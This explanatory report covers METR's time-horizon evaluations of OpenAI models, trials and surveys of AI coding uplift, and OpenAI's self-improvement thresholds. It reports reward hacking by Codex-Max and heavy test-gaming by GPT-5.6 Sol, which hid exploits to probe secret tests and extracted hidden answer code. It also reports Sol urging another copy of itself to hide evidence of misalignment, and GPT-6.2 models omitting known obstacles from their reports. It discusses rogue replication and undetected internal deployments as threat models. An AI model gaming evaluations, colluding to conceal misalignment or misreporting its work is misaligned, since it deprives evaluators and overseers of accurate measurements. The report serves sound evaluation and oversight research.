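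METR found that some failures came from seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the agent didn't have. Removing them raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, about 28%, so the faulty tasks had not hidden an unusually large improvement. METR warned that looking for faulty tasks only among failed runs biases the corrected horizon upwards, because it never removes tasks that were unfairly easy.

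Reward hacking had a somewhat larger effect. The monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR confirmed that 14 of them were cheating. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the top of the interval from 10 hours to 6. When METR counted the 14 runs as successes and removed the seven faulty tasks, the horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes, still well below 40 hours.

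METR also gave Codex-Max two software projects: a program that tells people when and where to look at the stars, and a text-based adventure game. METR estimated that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, though one attempt at the stargazing program made notably more progress.

### Why METR looked six months ahead

METR noted that if it had found GPT-5 dangerous, the best time to act would already have passed. OpenAI could have been using the model internally for some time before METR received access, and someone could have stolen its weights. A useful risk assessment therefore has to cover models still in development.

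METR's verdict on GPT-5 allowed for one further improvement no greater than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. That step had raised the time horizon from about 1 hour 30 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, so another proportional increase would have raised it to about 3 hours 20 minutes. METR later recognised that this limit was close to circular, because nobody can tell whether a new model falls within it without testing the model. For Codex-Max, METR instead considered what OpenAI might develop in the next six months.

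To make the forecast, METR repeatedly resampled its data. Each time, it estimated the horizon of Codex-Max and the rate at which OpenAI's models had been improving, then projected the horizon forward. It started each projection 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI already had a similar model internally by then. The 97.5th percentile of the projections, which only one in 40 exceeded, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought that most reasonable versions of this calculation would give an upper limit below 20 hours.

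The forecast assumed no major algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. It was also difficult to test on the existing tasks. METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, which suggests that the suite could measure horizons of about that length. METR had no similar evidence that it could measure a horizon of 40 hours.

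### Why 20 hours still seemed safe

METR expected agents with a 20-hour horizon to remain too unreliable to pose either danger. The agents' 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, or five hours, so they would fail more than one in five day-long tasks.

A tenfold speed-up leaves people a tenth of the time the work used to take. If they need 15% of the original time to check and correct the agent's code, the speed-up can't exceed 1/0.15, or about 6.7, even if the agent writes the code instantly. METR thought detailed review would take more than 10% of the original time in at least some areas. A company could skip the review, but with agents that failed this often, many mistakes would go undetected.

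For rogue replication, an agent would have to evade fraud teams and police trying to find it. METR expected this to require much more reliability than software tasks in a test environment. It also pointed out that agents had generally done worse in messy real settings than their test scores suggested. Some could solve hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when restocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

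These arguments support the claim that risk is low at 20 hours better than they support any particular danger threshold above it. They also assume that real-world performance will keep lagging behind test scores. If developers closed that gap by making agents more reliable, the danger could arrive at a shorter horizon than METR expected.

### How the forecast turned out

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives it a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's standard scoring and 13 hours if exploits count as successes. The article is AI-generated, so these figures need confirmation. If they are right, the model was well below METR's upper limit under standard scoring and just below it with exploits counted.

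Other companies' models came closer to the limit or exceeded it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, and METR later estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecast covered only OpenAI's models, so these results don't contradict it. But a forecast for the whole industry would have needed a higher limit, and the industry's most capable model matters more for judging overall danger.

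METR's change of task suite also complicates the comparison. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the forecast by the same proportion would bring it to almost 21 hours. GPT-5.4 would then be even further below the forecast, while Mythos Preview could be above or below it because METR had no reliable upper limit for that model's horizon.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not measure its time horizon reliably. METR (2026) reports detecting more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold, a simple setup in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

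METR normally counts cheating as failure. It also calculated what would happen if it excluded the cheating attempts or accepted them as successes:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

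Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most useful for estimating the horizon. METR therefore didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

#### A small example

A small example with METR's logistic curve shows the effect. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that take people one hour and ten that take people 16 hours. It solves eight of the short tasks and appears to solve six of the long ones, but it cheated on two of those six. With only two task lengths, the fitted curve passes exactly through both success rates.

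If the two cheating attempts count as failures, the agent's success rate on the long tasks is 4 out of 10. Its log-odds of success then fall by 1.79 over four doublings of task length, from ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, at one hour to ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, at 16 hours. At 0.45 per doubling, the log-odds reach zero after 1.39/0.45, or about 3.1 doublings, which gives a 50% horizon of 8.5 hours.

If the cheating attempts are excluded, the agent has solved 4 of 8 long tasks, so its horizon is exactly 16 hours. If they count as successes, it has solved 6 of 10, and its horizon is 50 hours. One more cheating attempt counted as a success would raise the rate to 7 of 10 and the horizon to about 1,250 hours.

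The horizon grows so quickly because the curve becomes almost flat. The agent now seems to do nearly as well on long tasks as on short ones, so the curve doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the data. Using the same slope for every model, as in Nguyen and Fithian's baseline version, would make the estimate more stable. With the slope fixed at 0.45 in this example, counting the two cheating attempts as successes would raise the horizon from 8.5 hours to about 19. But fixing the slope wouldn't show whether the agent could have solved those tasks honestly.

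Sol's horizon changed by a factor of at least 24, compared with about 1.4 for Codex-Max, probably in part because Sol was already close to the limit of the suite. METR also suspects that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the instructions influence how often models cheat, so some of the difference between models may depend on how evaluators set up the test.

### The verdict without a reliable horizon

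METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not significantly better at software and research tasks than the best existing models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

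This evidence makes a sudden jump to a 270-hour horizon unlikely, but the argument is weaker than the one METR made for GPT-5. It rules out full automation only if the best existing models were also incapable of it. In its report on Sol, METR does not repeat that claim, specify a concerning horizon, or forecast what OpenAI might develop next. Relying on the trend also makes it easier to dismiss a real break from it as a measurement error.

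Sol also concealed misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI reported, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared such behaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR credited the detection to OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its decision not to train against the model's reasoning text. Such training would have given the model a reason to conceal its intentions.

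METR could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because training may have taught them to hide misbehaviour rather than avoid it. METR says a test before release cannot determine which has happened, because that requires extensive access to the developer's internal systems.

### Independence and the move to company assessments

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on Codex-Max and Sol before publication. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and says their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight.

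The Codex-Max evaluation was also hurried. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and the final one on 7 November. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

These difficulties arise partly from assessing one model just before its release. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a plan to assess companies periodically instead. In a first trial, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made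 these deployments highly robust against security measures.

The companies had no right to approve that public report, although they could redact their own information or withdraw without an announcement. Assessing internal models also helps with the timing problem, because METR no longer has to wait for a release. METR has continued to test individual models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* focuses on what happens inside companies, including whether agents could cause serious harm undetected and how much AI automation accelerates progress.

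### Writing a horizon into a threshold

A company that set a capability threshold at 40 hours would have to specify much more than the number, including how to treat cheating, which alone could decide whether Sol was above the threshold. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, well below the threshold, but the top of the interval was exactly 40 hours. The other two estimates were far above the threshold.

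Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for comparing models, because it rewards only honest solutions. It is less suitable for a rule-out evaluation, because an agent that steals the answer to a 16-hour task has not shown whether it could have solved the task itself. For a safety decision, a developer should fix the exploit and run the task again. If there isn't time, the developer should report the horizon under both scoring rules and treat the model as possibly over the threshold if the higher figure crosses it.

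The developer also needs to define the threshold for a specific task suite and success rate, and should recalculate it whenever the suite changes. Otherwise a revision like the one in January 2026 could push a model over the threshold without any change in its abilities. These dangers can arise before release, so the developer would need to apply the threshold to its best internal model, with enough margin for whatever it expects to build before the next test.

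## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up developers

The dangers METR looked for in OpenAI's models included a tenfold speed-up of researchers, and a fivefold speed-up of progress is one way to reach OpenAI's Critical level. A time horizon describes what a model does alone, so a company with a threshold like these has to measure the speed-up itself. The most direct way is to time people doing the same kind of work with and without AI.

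### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial at METR, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

Each programmer listed real issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each issue to decide whether the programmer had to work without generative AI or could use any AI tools they liked, including none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working times and usually recorded their screens. Because they described the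 issues before the coin flip, access to AI couldn't affect what counted as a task. Studies that count lines of code lack this protection, since AI can make code longer without making it do more.

The programmers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

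The programmers' time predictions correlated fairly well with the actual times, so they could tell which issues would take longer, but not whether AI was helping. Outside experts did no better at judging AI's effect; economists and machine-learning researchers predicted time savings of almost 40%.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. For example, the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they slowed down more on issues they knew well. The team warned that AI might help much more on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The 19% figure comes from 16 people using tools that are now far out of date. The gap between how the programmers thought AI affected their speed and how it actually did will matter for longer, because companies still rely heavily on what their staff say about AI.

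### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
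| Returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| New programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both new intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect. METR also thinks the new estimates are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

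If developers withhold even a few tasks from a trial, the results can miss most of AI's benefit. For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take 3.8 hours each and the other two take 24 minutes each, so the total falls from 40 hours to 31.2, a saving of 22%. If the programmer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving is only 5%.

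The task times also became less reliable. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

METR concluded that AI was probably helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data was very weak evidence of how much more. An estimate that is probably too low can show that the speed-up has reached a safety threshold, but it can't show that the speed-up is still below the threshold, which is what a rule-out evaluation has to establish.

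METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

### Old tasks and new tasks

Records of people's normal work avoid the refusals. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. By this measure, AI sped up the tasks by a factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. The person with the largest speedup usually ran more than two agents at once, which a trial with one task at a time would miss.

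METR treats these figures as soft upper limits on the real benefit. The language model's estimates were usually longer than people's, and the transcripts leave out work done without AI. People also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes by one employee, about half of the work would not have been done without AI.

The size of a speed-up therefore depends on which tasks it covers. In METR (2026), an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. Each document or code change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, so the daily output goes from four documents and four changes to four documents and eight changes. There are three ways to calculate the uplift:

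- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours before, an uplift of 1.5.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times changes, it has risen from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 1.41.

Under some simplifying assumptions, the value figure lies between the other two whenever people divide their time sensibly. The range widens as AI gets faster. If code changes had taken five hours and AI cut them to one, the three figures would be 1.67, 3 and 2.24. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people do only because AI has made them quick, which can make the time savings look very large while adding little value.

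### The survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work (METR, 2026). They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported value of their work increased less, by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on which of three questions METR used.

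AI can speed up work by more than it increases the work's value. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, but the website may hardly matter to the research.

Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to what programmers in METR's first trial reported at about that time. They believed AI was making them 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually slower with it. The two groups differ, so the survey respondents may still have been right, but agreement between surveys is not enough to show that their answers are accurate.

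Other signs also pointed to overestimation. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It found public work from only two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

The sample was not representative either. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. It removed ten respondents with inconsistent answers, but people can answer consistently and still misjudge what a month without AI would be like. The survey is poor evidence of how much AI helped these technical workers, but it is good evidence of what they believed and a cheap way to track how those beliefs change.

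Surveys inside AI companies have the same weakness. METR (2026) thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its wording and small sample. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic employees reported gains of up to twelvefold in October 2026, and METR called this very weak evidence. METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge more accurately than the people using the tools.

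### From part of the work to all of it

Even a perfectly measured speed-up usually covers only part of a job. Let *s* be the share of time that a person spent on that part before AI, and let *b* be how many times faster AI makes it. If the whole job took one day, the unaffected part still takes 1 − *s* of a day, and the faster part now takes *s*/*b*. The overall speed is therefore:

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*b*)

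If half the work goes ten times as fast, the whole goes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times as fast.

Calculating the overall speed-up requires the share of the day that coding took before AI. If AI makes coding four times as fast and coding used to take half the day, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6. If coding takes half of an eight-hour day now, those four hours of coding would have taken 16 hours without AI. Adding four hours of meetings gives 20 hours of old work in eight, a speed-up of 2.5. Like the engineer's 12 hours of work in eight, the 2.5 figure can include tasks that weren't worth doing before AI.

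The formula also assumes that people keep doing the two kinds of work in the same proportions. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, shows that this gives the smallest possible gain for someone who divides their time sensibly. If coding can partly replace other work, for example because a researcher can run a quick simulation instead of thinking a problem through, it pays to do more of it. Economists describe how easily one activity can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ:

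overall gain = ((1 − *s*) + *s* × *b*^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0, the two activities must stay in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to the one above. In the example where half the work goes ten times as fast, the gain is 1.8 at σ = 0, about 3.2 as σ approaches 1, and 5.5 at σ = 2. If coding could replace the other work completely, the gain would be tenfold. So even if we know how much AI speeds up coding, we are still very uncertain how much it speeds up research.

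### Eight times as much code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to reduce this uncertainty by starting from how much code people produce. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI sped up nothing else. With σ = 1, research output is then proportional to the square root of code output, so researcher uplift is √8, or about 2.8, meaning that AI is as useful as making every researcher 2.8 times as fast at everything.

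The answer barely changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute:

| σ | Coding speed needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

At a low σ, researchers move away from coding, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to produce so much code. At a high σ, they move towards coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. These effects nearly cancel out, partly by luck, because they cancel best when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. Fixed proportions are impossible in this model, because if half the work had not sped up, researchers could at most have doubled their output of both code and everything else.

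The assumed share of time spent coding matters much more. At σ = 1, the same calculation gives an uplift of 8^0.3, or about 1.9, if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they used to spend 70%. Kwa used half because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, and says a more thorough analysis should vary this share.

Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research. Both assumptions are doubtful. When he instead assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value of 1.83 lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Researchers may also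 write code they hardly need, or write it because working with AI is fun.

Kwa still thinks the uplift at Anthropic is probably above 2, with 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026. He argues that longer code can't explain most of this increase, because AI was already writing most of the code when it began.

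Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single measure. Rush estimates that if AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and about half of the code has very little value, the amount of useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold, the square root of which is about 1.6. He is also more worried about whom Anthropic counts as a contributor. Rush and Kwa disagree mainly about how useful the extra code is. Anthropic could investigate this by checking a sample of the code.

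### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if every researcher at a company worked twice as fast, AI progress there would probably not double, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the speed of AI research is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where "labour" is how fast the researchers work. He also thinks that only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from research, with the rest coming from larger training runs. The table applies his estimates to two results from above, with computing power for experiments held constant:

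| | Half the work ten times as fast, fixed proportions | Kwa's estimate at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher uplift | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Speed of AI research | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Speed of AI progress | 1.3 | 1.5 |

On these estimates, doubling the speed of AI progress would require a researcher uplift of about 5.3. The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, the last figure in the table varies from 1.2 to 1.7. His estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic in April 2026 was about 1.55, much lower than Kwa's later estimate.

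Computing power could be a tighter limit than this formula implies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that faster researchers may add little if they can't run more experiments. But companies are also buying more computing power. At Kwa's figure of a threefold increase each year, Greenblatt's formula implies that research input would grow 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI. Individual uplift can also understate AI's effect, because it leaves out work that AI agents do without a person.

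Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI could keep speeding up its own development if staff numbers and computing power stopped growing. They measured AI's ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. For the speedup to continue, they calculated, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, the increase has been about 9% per point, although it seems to be growing. The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it could be too high if those reports are exaggerated. To improve the estimates, Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

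## OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds and internal measurements

OpenAI defines its thresholds for AI research automation by how much a model helps the company's own researchers and how fast its models improve. In September and November 2026, it published detailed records of how those researchers use AI agents. Outsiders can now compare the thresholds with some of what happens inside the company.

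### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement:

| Level | What the model must do | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
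| Critical | Fully automate AI research, shown either by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by model progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet its Critical standard |

OpenAI's High threshold is based on uplift, but OpenAI doesn't put a number on it. Suppose a researcher spends half the week on engineering, hands all of it to an assistant, and needs a tenth of the week to explain and check the work. What used to take a week now takes 0.6 of a week, an uplift of about 1.7. High is also meant as an early warning, because OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on safety research and security before a model reaches Critical.

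A model can meet the Critical level either by being a superhuman agent, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, or by speeding up progress, which it calls a lagging one. OpenAI's example of faster progress is an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 in four weeks instead of about 20. Three months at that pace would produce about three such improvements, which would take 15 months at the 2024 rate. A company that waited for this evidence would act very late. It would also have to work out how much of the speed-up the model had caused. If progress were five times as fast but extra computing power accounted for a factor of two, AI's contribution would be a factor of 2.5.

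The framework requires less when a model reaches High in self-improvement than when it reaches High in cybersecurity, where OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse and, for large-scale internal use, against misalignment. But a separate part of the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards once a model reaches High or Critical in any category.

OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity suggests how a Critical rating for self-improvement might work in practice. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's September report, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.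 Halting work only on the model that crossed the threshold could therefore leave most of the research running.

OpenAI's leaders make these decisions on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee. The framework is voluntary (Fortune, 2026), although EU law requires large developers to have such a policy. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, but the company still used the High and Critical levels for the models it released in November.

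### The tests in the system cards

OpenAI publishes a system card, a document on testing and safety, with each major model. In the card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI lists four tests of self-improvement:

- MLE-bench uses past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction models. The agent gets the data, trains a model, and succeeds if its result would have earned at least a bronze medal against the human entrants.
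- PaperBench gives the agent a published AI paper and asks it to write the code and reproduce the results from scratch. Each paper has a detailed checklist, so the agent can earn partial credit.
- OpenAI PRs is named after pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The agent gets OpenAI's internal code as it was before an employee changed it, along with a description of the change. Hidden tests check whether the agent's version works.
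- OPQA, short for OpenAI-Proof Q&A, asks the model to diagnose real problems that delayed OpenAI's projects by at least a day, such as a training run that behaved strangely.

OpenAI PRs is closest to the High level, since it consists of work that OpenAI's engineers have done. But someone has already decided what to change and described it, which is often a large part of the job. OPQA requires more independent diagnosis, but it has only 20 problems. A model that failed all of them could still have a true success rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. None of the four tests involves choosing a research direction, so even perfect scores would not show that a model had reached Critical.

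The framework's table of thresholds sets no pass mark for any test, so OpenAI has to judge what the scores imply. In July 2026, OpenAI found that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates the evaluations used to assess the High level from those included only for information. According to the card's conclusions, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold, GPT-6.2 Sol does not, and Astra is the first model OpenAI has deployed externally at that level.

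OpenAI therefore had not placed GPT-6 Astra at High when it released the model in September, even though its *Path to Astra* had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity two days earlier. The word "externally" leaves open whether an unreleased model had already reached High. This matters because the threshold is about a model's effect on OpenAI's own researchers, who may use it well before the public can.

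OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards so far to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. These measures go beyond what a High rating for self-improvement requires. But they don't show what that rating would have led to by itself, because GPT-6.2 Astra was also rated Critical for cybersecurity and OpenAI had been tightening its controls since the Hugging Face incident in July.

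### How OpenAI estimates agents' success

The system-card tests use fixed tasks, whereas OpenAI's research acceleration reports cover tasks that its researchers gave to agents in their daily work. The November report estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have needed, and OpenAI did not time people on the same tasks.

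OpenAI produced the estimates itself. For the September report, it used an AI agent to classify sessions from January to July. It counted only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome, and left out chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Naam notes that the November report used an updated method.

Leaving out unclear outcomes could make the reported success rate much too high or too low. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 30 clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are unclear. The reported success rate would be 30/65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The classifier can also misjudge a result that looks finished. According to the system card, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which could make such errors more common.

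The September report counted tasks as successes even when a human had intervened. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the November figures as tasks completed without intervention. If OpenAI instead counted assisted tasks as successes, as it had in September, and half of the successes still needed help, the unaided success rate on the longer tasks in October would be about 17%, not 35%.

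The estimated task lengths may also be wrong. If OpenAI's classifier gives longer times than people would, as METR's language model usually did, some of the tasks it labels as two to four hours long are shorter and easier than that.

### Good at monitoring, poor at serving code

Agents' success varies greatly with the kind of work. TechRadar, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) and the technology site ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) give these figures from the November report:

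| Kind of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems, which run finished models | 25% |

An agent that has to do several of these jobs in a row will often fail at one of them. If each result were independent, an agent would successfully build an environment, launch a run, monitor it and analyse the results only about 5% of the time (0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58). Such agents would be unreliable replacements for researchers, but they can still save a lot of time for a researcher who steps in at the difficult points.

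OpenAI warns that changes in the tasks researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March. For example, if 20% of the tasks were monitoring and 80% were serving code, the rates in the table would give an average success of 36%. If 60% were monitoring and 40% were serving code, the average would be 57%, even if the agents had not improved at either job. That 21-point rise is almost as large as the 23-point rise OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks.

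The published figures could instead understate how much the agents had improved if researchers began choosing harder tasks of the same length. In September, OpenAI said that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks by keeping a sample of old tasks and running each new model on it.

### Does real work lag the benchmarks?

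Naam's case that real work lags the benchmarks by a growing margin rests partly on his 16-minute estimate of agents' 80% horizon at OpenAI. The published success rates support him at 80% more than at 50%. Suppose METR's logistic curve applies to this work, and treat the two groups of tasks as lasting three and six hours. In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 at three hours and −0.62 at six, so they fell by 0.46 when the task length doubled. In March, they fell by 0.69. Extending these lines gives the following horizons:

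| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | about 19 months |

The 80% figures are less certain because they lie far outside the range of the two groups, but the October figure is close to Naam's own estimate. So he seems to be right that the length of task agents can do reliably has grown slowly. The length they can do with 50% success has grown much faster, though it has still taken longer to double than the 3.6 months METR reported.

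The size of the gap also depends on whose speed is used to measure the length of a task. If GPT-6 Astra's reported working week on METR's tasks means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that is 17 times the October figure for OpenAI's work. But OpenAI's classifier may assume the speed of an expert, who could be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, according to an estimate Naam mentions. If so, most of the difference at 50% could come from how the two organisations measure human time.

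The best reply to Naam is that a low 80% horizon may be a poor guide to how much agents speed up research, as long as OpenAI's researchers can check and correct the agents' work. Naam's evidence is strongest against the idea that agents could do research without people, which is closer to the Critical threshold than to High.

### The automated research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman predicted that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September, OpenAI said it had reached this goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

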